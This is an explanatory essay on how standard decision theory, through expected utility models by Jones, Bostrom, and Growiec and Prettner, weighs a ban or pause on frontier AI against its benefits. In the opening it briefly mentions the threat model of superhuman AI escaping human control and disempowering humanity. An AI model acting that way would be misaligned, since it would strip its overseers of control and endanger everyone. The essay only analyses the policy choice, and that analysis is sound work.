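# Can standard decision theory analyse a ban or pause on frontier AI research?

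## The choice and the theory

A moratorium on frontier AI is a halt to research on, or development of, the most capable general AI systems that exist or are being developed at a given time. People have called for one since 2023, mostly because they fear that systems far more capable than humans could escape human control and kill or permanently disempower everyone. Opponents answer that a halt would delay or prevent new medicines and economic growth, and might give a technological lead to whichever country keeps going. The choice therefore involves weighing an uncertain disaster against an uncertain benefit, and expected utility theory is a well-established way to analyse such choices. In this theory, a decider gives every possible outcome of an option a number for how good it is (its utility), multiplies each number by the outcome's probability, adds up the products and takes the option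 with the highest total. Standard decision theory is the view that a rational agent chooses in this way, with one probability function and one utility function.

Insurers and engineers routinely use versions of this method. People disagree about whether it also fits a choice in which one possible outcome is human extinction. The dispute is hard to follow without knowing what people want to halt and what the theory assumes.

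### What people have proposed

A moratorium can be a ban, which lasts until a new decision lifts it, or a pause, which has an end date or a stated condition for resuming. The best-known early call was for a pause. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published that March by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 31,000 people eventually signed it. The letter proposed that laboratories and outside experts use the time to write shared safety protocols, and that governments impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly by themselves. In its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute explained that it did not want to stop AI research in general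 or the use of products already on the market.

In October 2025 the same institute launched the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, which defines its subject as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" there is broad scientific consensus that developers will proceed safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in (Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). This is a pause of unknown length, and it amounts to a ban if the consensus never comes. The wording makes the two conditions necessary for lifting the prohibition, but not sufficient. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, denied that it was a moratorium "in the usual sense" and described it as a demand for adequate safety measures. He seems partly right, since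 ordinary licensing also keeps a drug off the market until somebody shows that it is safe.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, turned the idea into a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits training runs of more than 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps in training) and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Some models already public in 2025 had used more than the upper limit; the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24. The treaty would therefore keep new training runs smaller than some already completed, while people went on using existing systems. The coalition would also restrict research into better training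 methods. Such research has cut the computation needed for a given level of capability about threefold a year, and at that rate developers could soon train much more capable models within a fixed limit.

The MIRI halt could last decades. Scher and colleagues suggest that it might end once alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, has had several years of success and experts agree that its methods work. They would also want controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to continue development. They insist that the halt be worldwide because they estimate that if only America paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that an American–Chinese pause without global enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years.

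A bill that US Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled in September 2026 would permanently ban superintelligence, according to Barrett (2026) in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. It would also pause development of advanced AI until new federal safety rules are in place, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

Most of the calls that came from inside the AI industry in 2026 stop short of a moratorium. In June, as Quartz reported, Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. In July, AI company employees, including senior executives, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that they wanted the US government's help in building tools to slow AI down if that ever became necessary.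 The blogger thezvi reprinted the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* and stressed that the signatories had not asked for any change of pace yet. Two MIRI researchers, Barnett and Scher (2025), had already distinguished a moratorium from the ability to impose one. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, they call the global moratorium itself a Halt, and the legal and technical machinery for imposing one on demand an Off Switch. A person can want an Off Switch while still undecided about a Halt.

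Anthropic's chief executive wants to slow down but not to stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September essay, Amodei (2026) says he thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about aligning stronger ones. He now believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlines legislation with speed limits. He recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help to improve its successors. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait and postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training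 delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that six weeks is a lot in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use a forecasting model of AI progress to estimate how long such waits would delay superintelligence. In the model, a 60-day wait delays it by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are this short because research continues with the previous system, which is only slightly worse. These results depend on one model's assumptions, but four months is much less than the year or two that Amodei hopes for.

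| Proposal | What stops | For how long | Who is bound | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | All AI laboratories | The calendar, with safety protocols expected by then |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Open | Not specified | No earlier than scientific consensus on safety and public buy-in |
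| MIRI draft treaty, 2025 | Training above 10^24 FLOP and research towards superintelligence | Possibly decades | A US–China coalition, then all states | Proven alignment methods and other safeguards |
| Sanders bill, September 2026 | Superintelligence; advanced AI development | Permanently; temporarily | Developers under US law | Nothing; new federal safety rules |
| Employee letter, July 2026 | Nothing yet | – | The US government would support an international effort | – |
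| Amodei's essay, November 2026 | Use of a new model to improve later ones | 60 to 90 days per model | Frontier companies, by legislation | The calendar |

Other proposals fall between these. The AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, wants the United States and China to agree on a verified slowdown that delays superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look*. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for continuing to build while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would need safeguards in place before each step up, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. "Should we halt AI?" therefore covers several choices, and someone could sensibly favour one and reject another.

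### Acts, states, outcomes and the axioms

Decision theorists break a choice into three parts. Acts are the options open to the decider. States are ways the world might be that affect how the acts turn out and that the decider does not control. An outcome is what a given act leads to in a given state. If p(s) is the probability of state s, and u(a, s) is the utility of the outcome that act a leads to in that state, then the expected utility of the act is

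EU(a) = p(s₁) × u(a, s₁) + p(s₂) × u(a, s₂) + …

with one term for each state.

It is fair to ask why anyone should multiply and add, when they could (for example) look only at the worst that might happen. The usual answer is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1947 edition of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. They did not assume that people carry utilities around in their heads. They started from preferences between lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities, and laid down conditions on those preferences. Textbooks now usually list four:

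- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone who finds the loss of AI's benefits and a small chance of extinction simply incomparable does not satisfy this.
- Transitivity: an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: an agent who prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C, whatever C is, and likewise for any other odds. The part that the two gambles have in common makes no difference.
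- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. It follows that no outcome is so bad that a small enough chance of it could never be worth taking.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent satisfies all four axioms, it ranks lotteries exactly as if it were comparing their expected utilities under some utility function. That function is unique except that its zero point and unit can be chosen freely, as on a temperature scale.

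Probabilities are rarely known outside games of chance, and there are no past cases of superintelligence from which to estimate how often it leads to disaster. A theorem that the statistician Leonard Savage proved in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) is therefore more relevant to a moratorium. Savage started with preferences between acts whose outcomes depend on states of the world, with no probabilities supplied. He used a longer list of axioms, including the "sure-thing principle", which plays the role of independence. He showed that an agent whose preferences satisfy these axioms chooses as if they had a single probability function and a utility function.

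Both theorems show that if your preferences meet certain conditions, you can be described in a certain way. Neither mathematician proved that anybody's preferences meet those conditions or ought to, so those claims need separate arguments. The best-known argument for transitivity is that an agent who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each swap and end up where they began, only poorer. Satisfying the axioms also doesn't make a belief accurate. Two people can obey all of Savage's axioms while one puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and the other at 90%. The future of AI is also far from the kind of problem Savage thought people could apply the theory to. He limited its use to fairly simple, self-contained problems, which he called small worlds, because nobody can list in advance everything that might matter to a life.

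Utilities are also easy to misread. If catastrophe has a utility of 0 and successful AI has a utility of 1, giving a halted world a utility of 0.9 means that the agent is indifferent between that world for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of catastrophe. It does not mean that life in the halted world is 90% as pleasant as life with successful AI. The 0.9 already includes however much the agent dislikes gambling with such stakes.

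### The smallest decision table

A simple model of the choice has two acts, proceed and halt, and two states. In one state, frontier AI would go well if people built it, and in the other it would end in catastrophe if they built it. The bad state has probability p. Catastrophe has utility 0, successful AI has utility 1, and a halted world has utility h, which lies between 0 and 1.

| | AI would go well (probability 1 − p) | AI would be catastrophic (probability p) | Expected utility |
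|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 1 | 0 | 1 − p |
| Halt | h | h | h |

Proceeding is better when 1 − p is greater than h, that is, when p is less than 1 − h. The two acts are equally good when p equals 1 − h, which is called the break-even probability.

Suppose h is 0.9, because the decider thinks a world without more powerful AI keeps most of what is worth having. The break-even chance of catastrophe is then 10%, so they should proceed at 5% (0.95 against 0.9) and halt at 20% (0.8 against 0.9). Now suppose h is 0.5, because the decider expects successful AI to end most disease and poverty and values that highly. Break-even rises to 50%, and at a 20% chance of catastrophe this decider should proceed (0.8 against 0.5), while the first should halt even though they agree about how dangerous AI is. Much of the disagreement over a moratorium is about h, even when people argue about p.

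The table can also show the assumptions behind a policy position. Scher and colleagues hold that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough for governments to halt. An expected utility maximiser would agree only if h is above 0.9. Somebody who values the halted world less and still agrees must be relying on another rule of choice or on a moral constraint. At one point, however, Scher and colleagues do recommend ordinary weighing. They want world leaders to weigh the likelihood and consequences of the various risks and benefits for different lengths of pause.

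Even supporters of a halt do not believe that the halted world would be perfectly safe, as the calculation has assumed so far. Scher and colleagues worry that a government might secretly build superintelligence during the halt, and say leaders may have to weigh that danger against the danger of ending the agreement and building it themselves. Barnett and Scher rate the risks of loss of control, misuse and war in their Halt scenario as low but not zero, and they rate the risk of lasting rule by something like an authoritarian regime as moderate. Let q be the probability that catastrophe comes despite the halt. Halting is then worth (1 − q) × h, and the break-even probability becomes 1 − (1 − q) × h.

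| Value of the halted world | Break-even if q = 0 | Break-even if q = 5% | Break-even if q = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| h = 0.9 | 10% | 14.5% | 28% |
| h = 0.5 | 50% | 52.5% | 60% |

The correction matters most to those who think well of the halted world. With h at 0.9, a 5% risk of catastrophe during the halt raises the tolerable risk of proceeding by almost half; with h at 0.5 it hardly changes anything. (For the comparison to be fair, p has to cover every catastrophe that might follow if people proceed, including the wars and pandemics that could happen either way.)

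In the November essay, Amodei recalls people who imagined building AI as a throw of cosmic dice with some fixed chance of disaster. He rejects this view because he thinks the size of the risk depends on how developers build and how societies govern them. He is right that a single p leaves this out, but the theory can easily include it if we split "proceed" into several acts, such as racing, building with outside evaluators, or building with waiting periods, and give each its own probability of catastrophe. (Savage kept the probabilities of states independent of acts. In *The Logic of Decision*, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey later developed a version that uses the probability of each outcome given the act.) If racing carries a 30% risk and careful building 5%, a decider with h at 0.9 should prefer careful building to halting, and halting to racing. But a careful path helps only a decider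 who can choose it, and one company has limited power over how the others build.

"Halt" also needs to be split, because its value, h, depends on the proposal. Under a ban, h is the value of a world that goes without more advanced AI for as long as the ban holds. Under a pause, h is mostly the value of building AI later, perhaps more safely, minus what is lost by the delay. The same person can therefore consistently put h at 0.5 for the Sanders bill's permanent ban and at 0.95 for a pause like the one proposed in the 2023 letter. Amodei's waiting periods barely fit in the "halt" row.

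### Three questions that people run together

Someone who says that decision theory cannot handle the moratorium may mean one of three things. They may mean that the theory cannot represent the choice, either because no table of acts, states and outcomes captures it or because a reasonable person's preferences about it break one of the axioms. They may grant that a table exists but deny that anyone can fill it in with trustworthy numbers. Or they may accept both the table and the numbers and still refuse to choose the act with the highest expected utility. These complaints are independent. For example, a person might have coherent preferences and no idea what p is. Their choices will still imply some value of p, because Savage's theorem derives a probability from any preferences that satisfy his axioms, but that value may be only a guess.

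Several features are said to make this choice special, and they raise different objections to using standard decision theory. Two of them cast doubt on whether the theory can represent the choice. Extinction may be so bad that no chance of it is small enough to accept, which would violate continuity. "Halt" may also not be an act that any single agent can perform, since governments and companies each control only their own part in it. The lack of any precedent makes the numbers hard to estimate, and experts who have studied the matter for years still disagree widely about p. Timing matters too, because a government can lift a halt but nobody can undo an extinction, and the evidence may look quite different in five years. A table with one decision leaves this out, but a larger table that includes later decisions can account for it.

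The remaining features concern whether to follow the theory's answer. Some people think a cautious agent may give the worst outcomes more weight than their utilities and probabilities give them, or may follow a precautionary rule that does not require probabilities. Others object to the gamble on moral grounds. For the earlier decider with h at 0.5, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, the calculation clearly favours proceeding. That decider could check every step and still think it wrong to expose eight billion people to a one-in-five chance of death without asking them.

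## How much risk the standard models accept

Governments routinely put a price on small risks of death, for instance when they decide how much to spend on safer roads. Since 2023 several economists and a philosopher have applied similar methods to AI. Their models are elaborate versions of the small decision table, and replace the guess at h, the value of a halted world, with an estimate based on income, length of life and attitudes to risk. These estimates run from about 0.03 to more than 0.9999, so the break-even probability of human extinction, 1 − h, runs from 97% down to about one in 87,000, even though all the models use expected utility maximisation.

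### Jones's stopping rule

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that people can use an advanced AI for as many years as they like. Each year of use makes consumption per person grow at the rate g and carries a probability δ that the AI kills everyone. After T years, consumption has risen from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT). Survivors keep the final level of consumption for good. If u(c) is the utility of a year lived at consumption c, and death counts as zero, the best T is the one that maximises

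e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)).

Running the AI a little longer adds a chance δ of losing u(c). It also raises consumption by the fraction g, which is worth g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the utility of one more unit of consumption. It pays to continue while the gain exceeds the loss, and to stop when

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones starts from a typical American figure of $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left. That is $250,000 a year, or about six times the average consumption of $40,000, so the left side starts at about 6. The rule is to run the AI until this value reaches g/δ. The value rises as people grow richer because they have more to lose by dying and gain less from another dollar.

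In Jones's main example, AI brings 10% yearly growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, so g/δ is 10. He says the risk figures are made up. He first uses logarithmic utility, in which every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. The value of life then rises one for one with the natural logarithm of consumption. For the value of life to rise from 6 to 10, consumption must grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, which takes 40 years at 10% growth. The chance of surviving those 40 years is e^(−0.4), or about 67%. A decision-maker with this utility function therefore accepts about a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for about a two-in-three chance of living standards 55 times today's.

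If the yearly risk is 2% instead, g/δ falls to 5. The value of life already exceeds that, so the best choice is never to start. Each year of use would bring a 10% gain in consumption, but also a 2% chance of losing something worth six years' consumption, which is an average loss of 12% of a year's consumption.

The jump from 40 years to none sounds like a fault in the model, but the change between them is gradual. At a yearly risk of 1.5% the same formula gives just under seven years of use and a total risk of about 10%; the zero point comes at 1.67%. What happens in the other direction is odder. At a yearly risk of 0.5%, the best plan is to run the AI for 140 years, with a total risk of 50%. A safer technology leaves people in more danger overall because they use it for so much longer. (By then consumption would be more than a million times today's, and nobody knows what a utility function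 looks like out there.)

### What ordinary risk aversion changes

The theory does not require logarithmic utility. Economists commonly use a family of utility functions with one adjustable number, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. Logarithmic utility has a coefficient of 1. Suppose a coin toss will either double or halve a person's consumption. Someone with a coefficient of 1 is indifferent to taking the toss. Someone with a coefficient of 2 would give up to a fifth of their consumption to avoid it, and someone with a coefficient of 3 would give up almost a third. All three maximise expected utility, and their caution comes entirely from the curve of their utility functions.

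When the coefficient is above 1, utility has a ceiling. With a coefficient of 2 and today's consumption set at 1, Jones's utility function is 7 − 1/c. A year of life is worth 6 now and could never be worth more than 7, however rich people became. Under the stopping rule, AI then runs for only four and a half years, which raises consumption by 57% and carries a total risk of 4%. With a coefficient of 3, the figures are about two and a half years, 27% and 2%.

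Jones's second model is closer to the choice about a moratorium. The danger comes once, when AI is adopted, and without AI growth continues at 2% a year. If AI raises growth to 10%, the break-even probability is 35% with a coefficient just above 1, 4.9% with a coefficient of 2, and 1.9% with 3. (On slides for a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) gives "2% or less" for both 2 and 3, which is true only of 3.) Even an AI that made everyone infinitely rich at once would justify a risk of only 7.1% with a coefficient of 2, or 2.6% with 3, because of the ceiling on utility. With a coefficient of 1 or less there is no ceiling, and infinite wealth justifies any risk short of certain death.

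The break-even probability is much higher if AI also makes people live longer. Jones's baseline death rate is 1% a year, which means a life expectancy of 100 years. If successful AI halves that rate, the break-even probability rises from 4.9% to 29% with a coefficient of 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% with a coefficient of 3. A rich person gains little from more goods but a lot from more years in which to enjoy them. A decider in this model also treats death from cancer and death from AI as equally bad, and will accept a higher risk of one in exchange for a large enough reduction in the other.

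### Roulette or surgery

Longer life is almost the whole of the argument in a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He adopts a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, and leaves future generations aside. His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He puts the average person's remaining life at 40 years, roughly the difference between global life expectancy and the median age. He supposes that successful superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, it lengthens the average life when

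(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when x is below about 97%.

The general condition allows for better lives as well as longer ones. Let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly death rates without and with successful superintelligence, and q₀ and q₁ the quality of a year of life in each case. Launching is better when

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

If superintelligence added only 20 years to the remaining 40, the threshold would drop to 1 − 40/60, or one third. If those 60 years were also twice as good, the threshold would return to two thirds. Doubling the quality of life without lengthening it would justify a risk of 50%.

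People who want a halt often compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks a better comparison is a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient still has the disease after declining the operation, whereas a roulette player who puts the gun down loses nothing. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that everyone now alive will die within decades if nothing changes. The two comparisons assume different values of h, which is nearly 1 in roulette, so that hardly any risk is worth taking, but may be close to 0 for a dying patient.

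Bostrom also allows that the thousandth year of life may be worth less than the fortieth. He notes that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. He uses the same family of utility functions as Jones, but applies it to years of life instead of consumption, with a coefficient of 0.26 from research in health economics. A life of 1,400 years is then worth about 14 times as much as one of 40 years, instead of 35 times. Someone with this utility function would refuse the coin toss, but the 97% threshold falls only to about 93%.

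Discounting matters far more. If people care 3% less about each year than about the one before, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year today, and the extra centuries add almost nothing to the sum. The threshold falls to 44%, or to 35% if the decision-maker is also risk-averse about years.

None of these figures is a recommended level of risk. When Bostrom's model allows waiting while safety improves, a delay is often better than launching at once. In a preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

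### A planner who accepts almost nothing

Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)*, a revision of a 2025 paper. They ask what a benevolent planner would decide about an AI that can do all economically valuable work better than people. In their optimistic case, the AI takes over society's main decisions and raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. If its goals are wrong, everybody dies immediately. The planner discounts the future at 3% a year.

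With logarithmic utility, this planner would accept a 45% chance of extinction. With a coefficient of 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, it would accept 0.28% (one passage in the paper mistakenly gives 0.0028%), and with a coefficient of 2, about one in 87,000. If extinction were certain but came later, the planner with a coefficient of 1.5 would build the AI only if humanity had at least 196 years left after the takeover, compared with 42 years under logarithmic utility. If the danger keeps growing with consumption, the planner with a coefficient of 1.5 should never build it.

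A coefficient of 2 justifies a risk of 4.9% in Jones's model but practically none in Growiec and Prettner's, even though growth there is three times as fast, because the two models value a year of life differently. Jones chose his utility function so that a year of life would be worth six years' consumption, the American figure. Growiec and Prettner set utility at zero for somebody who consumes just enough to survive, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that much. (They probably entered consumption in dollars and left subsistence at one.) With a coefficient of 1.5, people then already have 99.5% of the greatest possible utility, so unlimited wealth could add only half a per cent, and a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption. At Jones's $40,000 a year that is $17 million, compared with his $250,000.

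If we keep their growth rates, discount rate and coefficient of 1.5 but value a year of life at six years' consumption, the acceptable risk rises from 0.28% to about 16%. With a coefficient of 2, it rises to about 8%. Most of this planner's extreme caution therefore seems to come from a choice of units. Their broader finding, that the answer depends heavily on whether utility has a ceiling, still holds after this correction.

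### One rule, many answers

| Model | What successful AI brings | Risk-aversion coefficient | Value of the halted world (h) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | 10% growth instead of 2% | 1.01 | 0.65 | 35% |
| Jones | The same | 2 | 0.95 | 4.9% |
| Jones | The same, and half the death rate | 2 | 0.71 | 29% |
| Growiec and Prettner | 30% growth instead of 1.75% | 1 | 0.55 | 45% |
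| Growiec and Prettner | The same | 1.5 | 0.997 | 0.28% |
| Growiec and Prettner, with Jones's value of life | The same | 1.5 | 0.84 | 16% |
| Bostrom | 1,400 more years of life instead of 40 | 0 | 0.03 | 97% |
| Bostrom, with 3% discounting | The same | 0 | 0.56 | 44% |
| Bostrom | 60 more years of life instead of 40 | 0 | 0.67 | 33% |

(The coefficient applies to consumption in the economists' models and to years of life in Bostrom's.)

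We can test whether the inputs explain the spread by swapping them between models. Jones's one-time model with a coefficient of 2 gives a break-even probability of 4.9%. If successful AI instead cuts the death rate to Bostrom's 1 in 1,400 a year, the break-even probability rises to 50%. Bostrom's formula gives 97%, but this falls to 46% with Jones's inputs, a life expectancy of 100 years in the halted world and a discount rate of 1%. These changes shrink the gap between the two models from 92 percentage points to about four. The remaining gap is mostly the value of the extra consumption, which Bostrom's formula leaves out.

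So somebody who finds 97% absurd, or 0.28% timid, does not yet have a reason to reject expected utility theory. They may only disagree about how long people would live, how much a distant year matters or what would happen without the AI.

### Disputes about the inputs

Jones prefers coefficients above 1, as do Growiec and Prettner. The economist Danial Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, points to evidence for lower ones. Studies of how much people pay to avoid small risks of death find that the value of a life rises with income, but usually no faster than income itself. In Jones's framework, that implies a coefficient between about 0.3 and 0.8. With a coefficient of 0.5 and a 1% yearly risk, the value of life in Jones's stopping rule falls as people get richer and never reaches 10. Utility grows faster than the chance of survival shrinks,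 so the decider should run the AI for ever, even though extinction is then virtually certain.

Jones calls a similar result "unappealing" and takes it as a reason to use coefficients above 1. This argument judges a coefficient by the result it produces, so it will not persuade anyone who trusts the original coefficient. A better reply is that the studies compare people on ordinary incomes, so they cannot show how much better life would be at 55 times today's consumption, let alone a million times. The utility curve may well bend gently over the range economists can observe and flatten out beyond it, but then the result depends on a part of the curve for which there is no evidence.

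Another objection concerns the value Bostrom places on centuries of extra life. On what he calls the "full cup" view, dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living far beyond it adds little. If so, success is worth much less, and the young have more to lose from an early launch. Bostrom replies that people who hold this view are picturing old age as it is now, with its illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but little evidence that a 900th year would be worth as much as an 81st, which the 97% figure assumes.

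The baseline is just as uncertain. Bostrom puts average remaining life at 40 years, assuming that medicine without superintelligence achieves nothing remarkable. If medicine raised that average to 200 years, the threshold would be 86%; if it reached 1,400 years by itself, no risk would be worth taking for the sake of longevity. A halted world is also worth more if it keeps existing AI systems for medical research, as it would under the MIRI treaty. Bostrom acknowledges that a breakthrough against ageing would make long postponements attractive, but he also argues that the halted world faces growing dangers from other technologies, which lower h.

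All three models treat extinction as a large number of individual deaths. Jones concedes that in his models a 10% chance that everybody dies is exactly as bad as the certain death of a tenth of the population, and he notes that many people would consider the first much worse. Growiec and Prettner trace the same instinct to evolution, because families and groups can survive individual deaths by having children but cannot recover from losing everyone at once. They suggest that a higher discount rate can represent this extra aversion. That may work for a danger that builds up over decades, but it does very little for an immediate one. In their results, raising the discount rate from 3% to 5% leaves the acceptable risk at 0.28% when the coefficient is 1.5.

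Finally, the inputs differ from person to person, and a single h for humanity hides those differences. With logarithmic utility and a yearly risk of 2%, an average American should never start the AI in Jones's first model. Someone who lives on a tenth as much should run it for about 13 years and accept a 23% chance of extinction. Bostrom points out that, by the same reasoning, the old and the sick should want superintelligence sooner than the young and healthy. The entrepreneurs who build AI may also tolerate more risk than everyone else, as Jones suggests in *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), an article from Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR.

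### Spending on safety instead of stopping

In his later paper, Jones assumes that people will build advanced AI anyway and asks how much they should spend to make it less dangerous. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a death rate of about 0.3%.

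What people are willing to pay to remove a risk is not yet what they should spend, because the spending may not work. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, the best share satisfies

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. An average American's remaining life is worth about 180 years of consumption. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, so s is about 1.8% of GDP.

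Jones's full model gives a higher figure. The baseline case assumes a 1% risk of extinction over the next ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight. Since nobody knows the true values, Jones also ran the model ten million times with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP across the runs. It was zero in a third of them, because the risk was small or spending could do little to reduce it.

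Lashkari doubts the comparison with Covid. In the pandemic, people could count the deaths and knew what they were paying for, whereas it is unclear what anyone would buy by spending a tenth of GDP on AI safety. He suggests that climate change, on which the United States spends roughly 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP, is a closer parallel. This is a fair objection to the effectiveness figures, which are guesses, but it doesn't affect the calculation of what a real reduction in risk would be worth.

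These results also show that a risk below the break-even probability can still be worth spending heavily to reduce. Jones uses a coefficient of 2 in the spending model. With that coefficient, going ahead at a 1% risk is better than giving up AI for good in his earlier model, where the limit is 4.9%. Yet in the spending model, reducing that same 1% risk is worth a sixth of national income.

Lashkari observes that most proposals for reducing the danger would also affect how fast AI develops, so spending on safety is hard to separate from slowing down. A pause can be understood as giving up time in exchange for safety. Growiec and Prettner's planner with logarithmic utility, who would accept a 45% chance of extinction rather than give up AI permanently, would also give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% chance. At 30% growth, that would put people only about seven years behind,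 so the sacrifice is less extreme than it sounds. On the same assumptions, this planner should reject a ban at any risk below 45%, but should agree to a pause of up to eight years if it would eliminate a 10% risk.

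## Whether extinction can be given a utility

Jones, Bostrom, and Growiec and Prettner all weigh extinction against higher incomes and longer lives. Many people who want a moratorium object to this comparison because they feel that the end of humanity does not belong on the same scale as other losses, and that anyone who puts a number on it has misunderstood what is at stake. Some versions of this objection would stop expected utility theory from working at all, while others would only make the loss assigned to extinction much larger.

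### Infinitely bad

The continuity axiom conflicts with the view that some gains are too small to justify any risk of extinction. Let B be a very good world, A the same world with one extra minute of happy life for one person, and C extinction. Continuity implies that a gamble between A and C is better than B if the probability of C is small enough. Many people would refuse that gamble however small the risk. Defenders of the axiom usually reply that everyone takes such risks. Someone who goes back across a busy road for a dropped banknote accepts a tiny chance of death for a tiny gain, and we don't consider them irrational. But a defence of the axiom has to show that refusing such a risk is irrational, and the example shows only that taking it is reasonable.

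The simplest way to build the refusal into the theory is to give extinction a utility of minus infinity. The problem, as the philosopher Martin Smith explains in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, is that minus infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still minus infinity. Suppose a doctor has three medicines for a fatal disease, and the medicines themselves have a 20%, 1% and 0.000001% chance of killing the patient. If death is infinitely bad, all three have the same expected utility as leaving the patient to die, so under the theory the doctor may choose any of the four options.

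If extinction is infinitely bad, a moratorium also has an expected utility of minus infinity, because a halted world would still carry some risk of extinction, if only from nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. The two options are then equally bad, even if the chance of extinction is 90% for one and 0.1% for the other. A supporter of a ban who calls extinction infinitely bad therefore cannot say that a ban is better.

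A lexical ordering avoids this. Each outcome gets two numbers, say (−1, 0) for extinction and (0, x) for a world of quality x in which people survive. The decider works out the expected value of each number separately, compares the first expected values, and uses the second only to break a tie. As Smith points out, the doctor now has to choose the safest medicine. The decider gives up continuity but can keep von Neumann and Morgenstern's other axioms.

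For the moratorium, this means choosing whichever option has the lower probability of extinction. The value of the halted world, h, does not affect the choice, and neither do the cures or the economic growth. If proceeding carries a 5% risk, this decider halts when the risk from halting is 4.9%, whatever benefits are lost, and proceeds when it is 5.1%.

A person who puts survival above everything still has to ask whether a halt would make extinction less likely overall, and that depends on how long it lasts. Suppose, purely for illustration, that dangers unrelated to AI bring a 1% chance of extinction per century, and that a successful superintelligence would remove them. Under a permanent ban, the risk of extinction would reach 5% in a little over five centuries. Over any longer period, the ban would be more dangerous than building superintelligence today at a 5% risk. A temporary pause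 does better than either. It should continue as long as another year of research lowers the risk from AI by more than the 0.01 percentage points or so that other dangers add in that year. Someone who puts survival first might therefore wait for generations, but not for ever. If superintelligence did nothing about the other dangers, a permanent ban would again be the safest choice.

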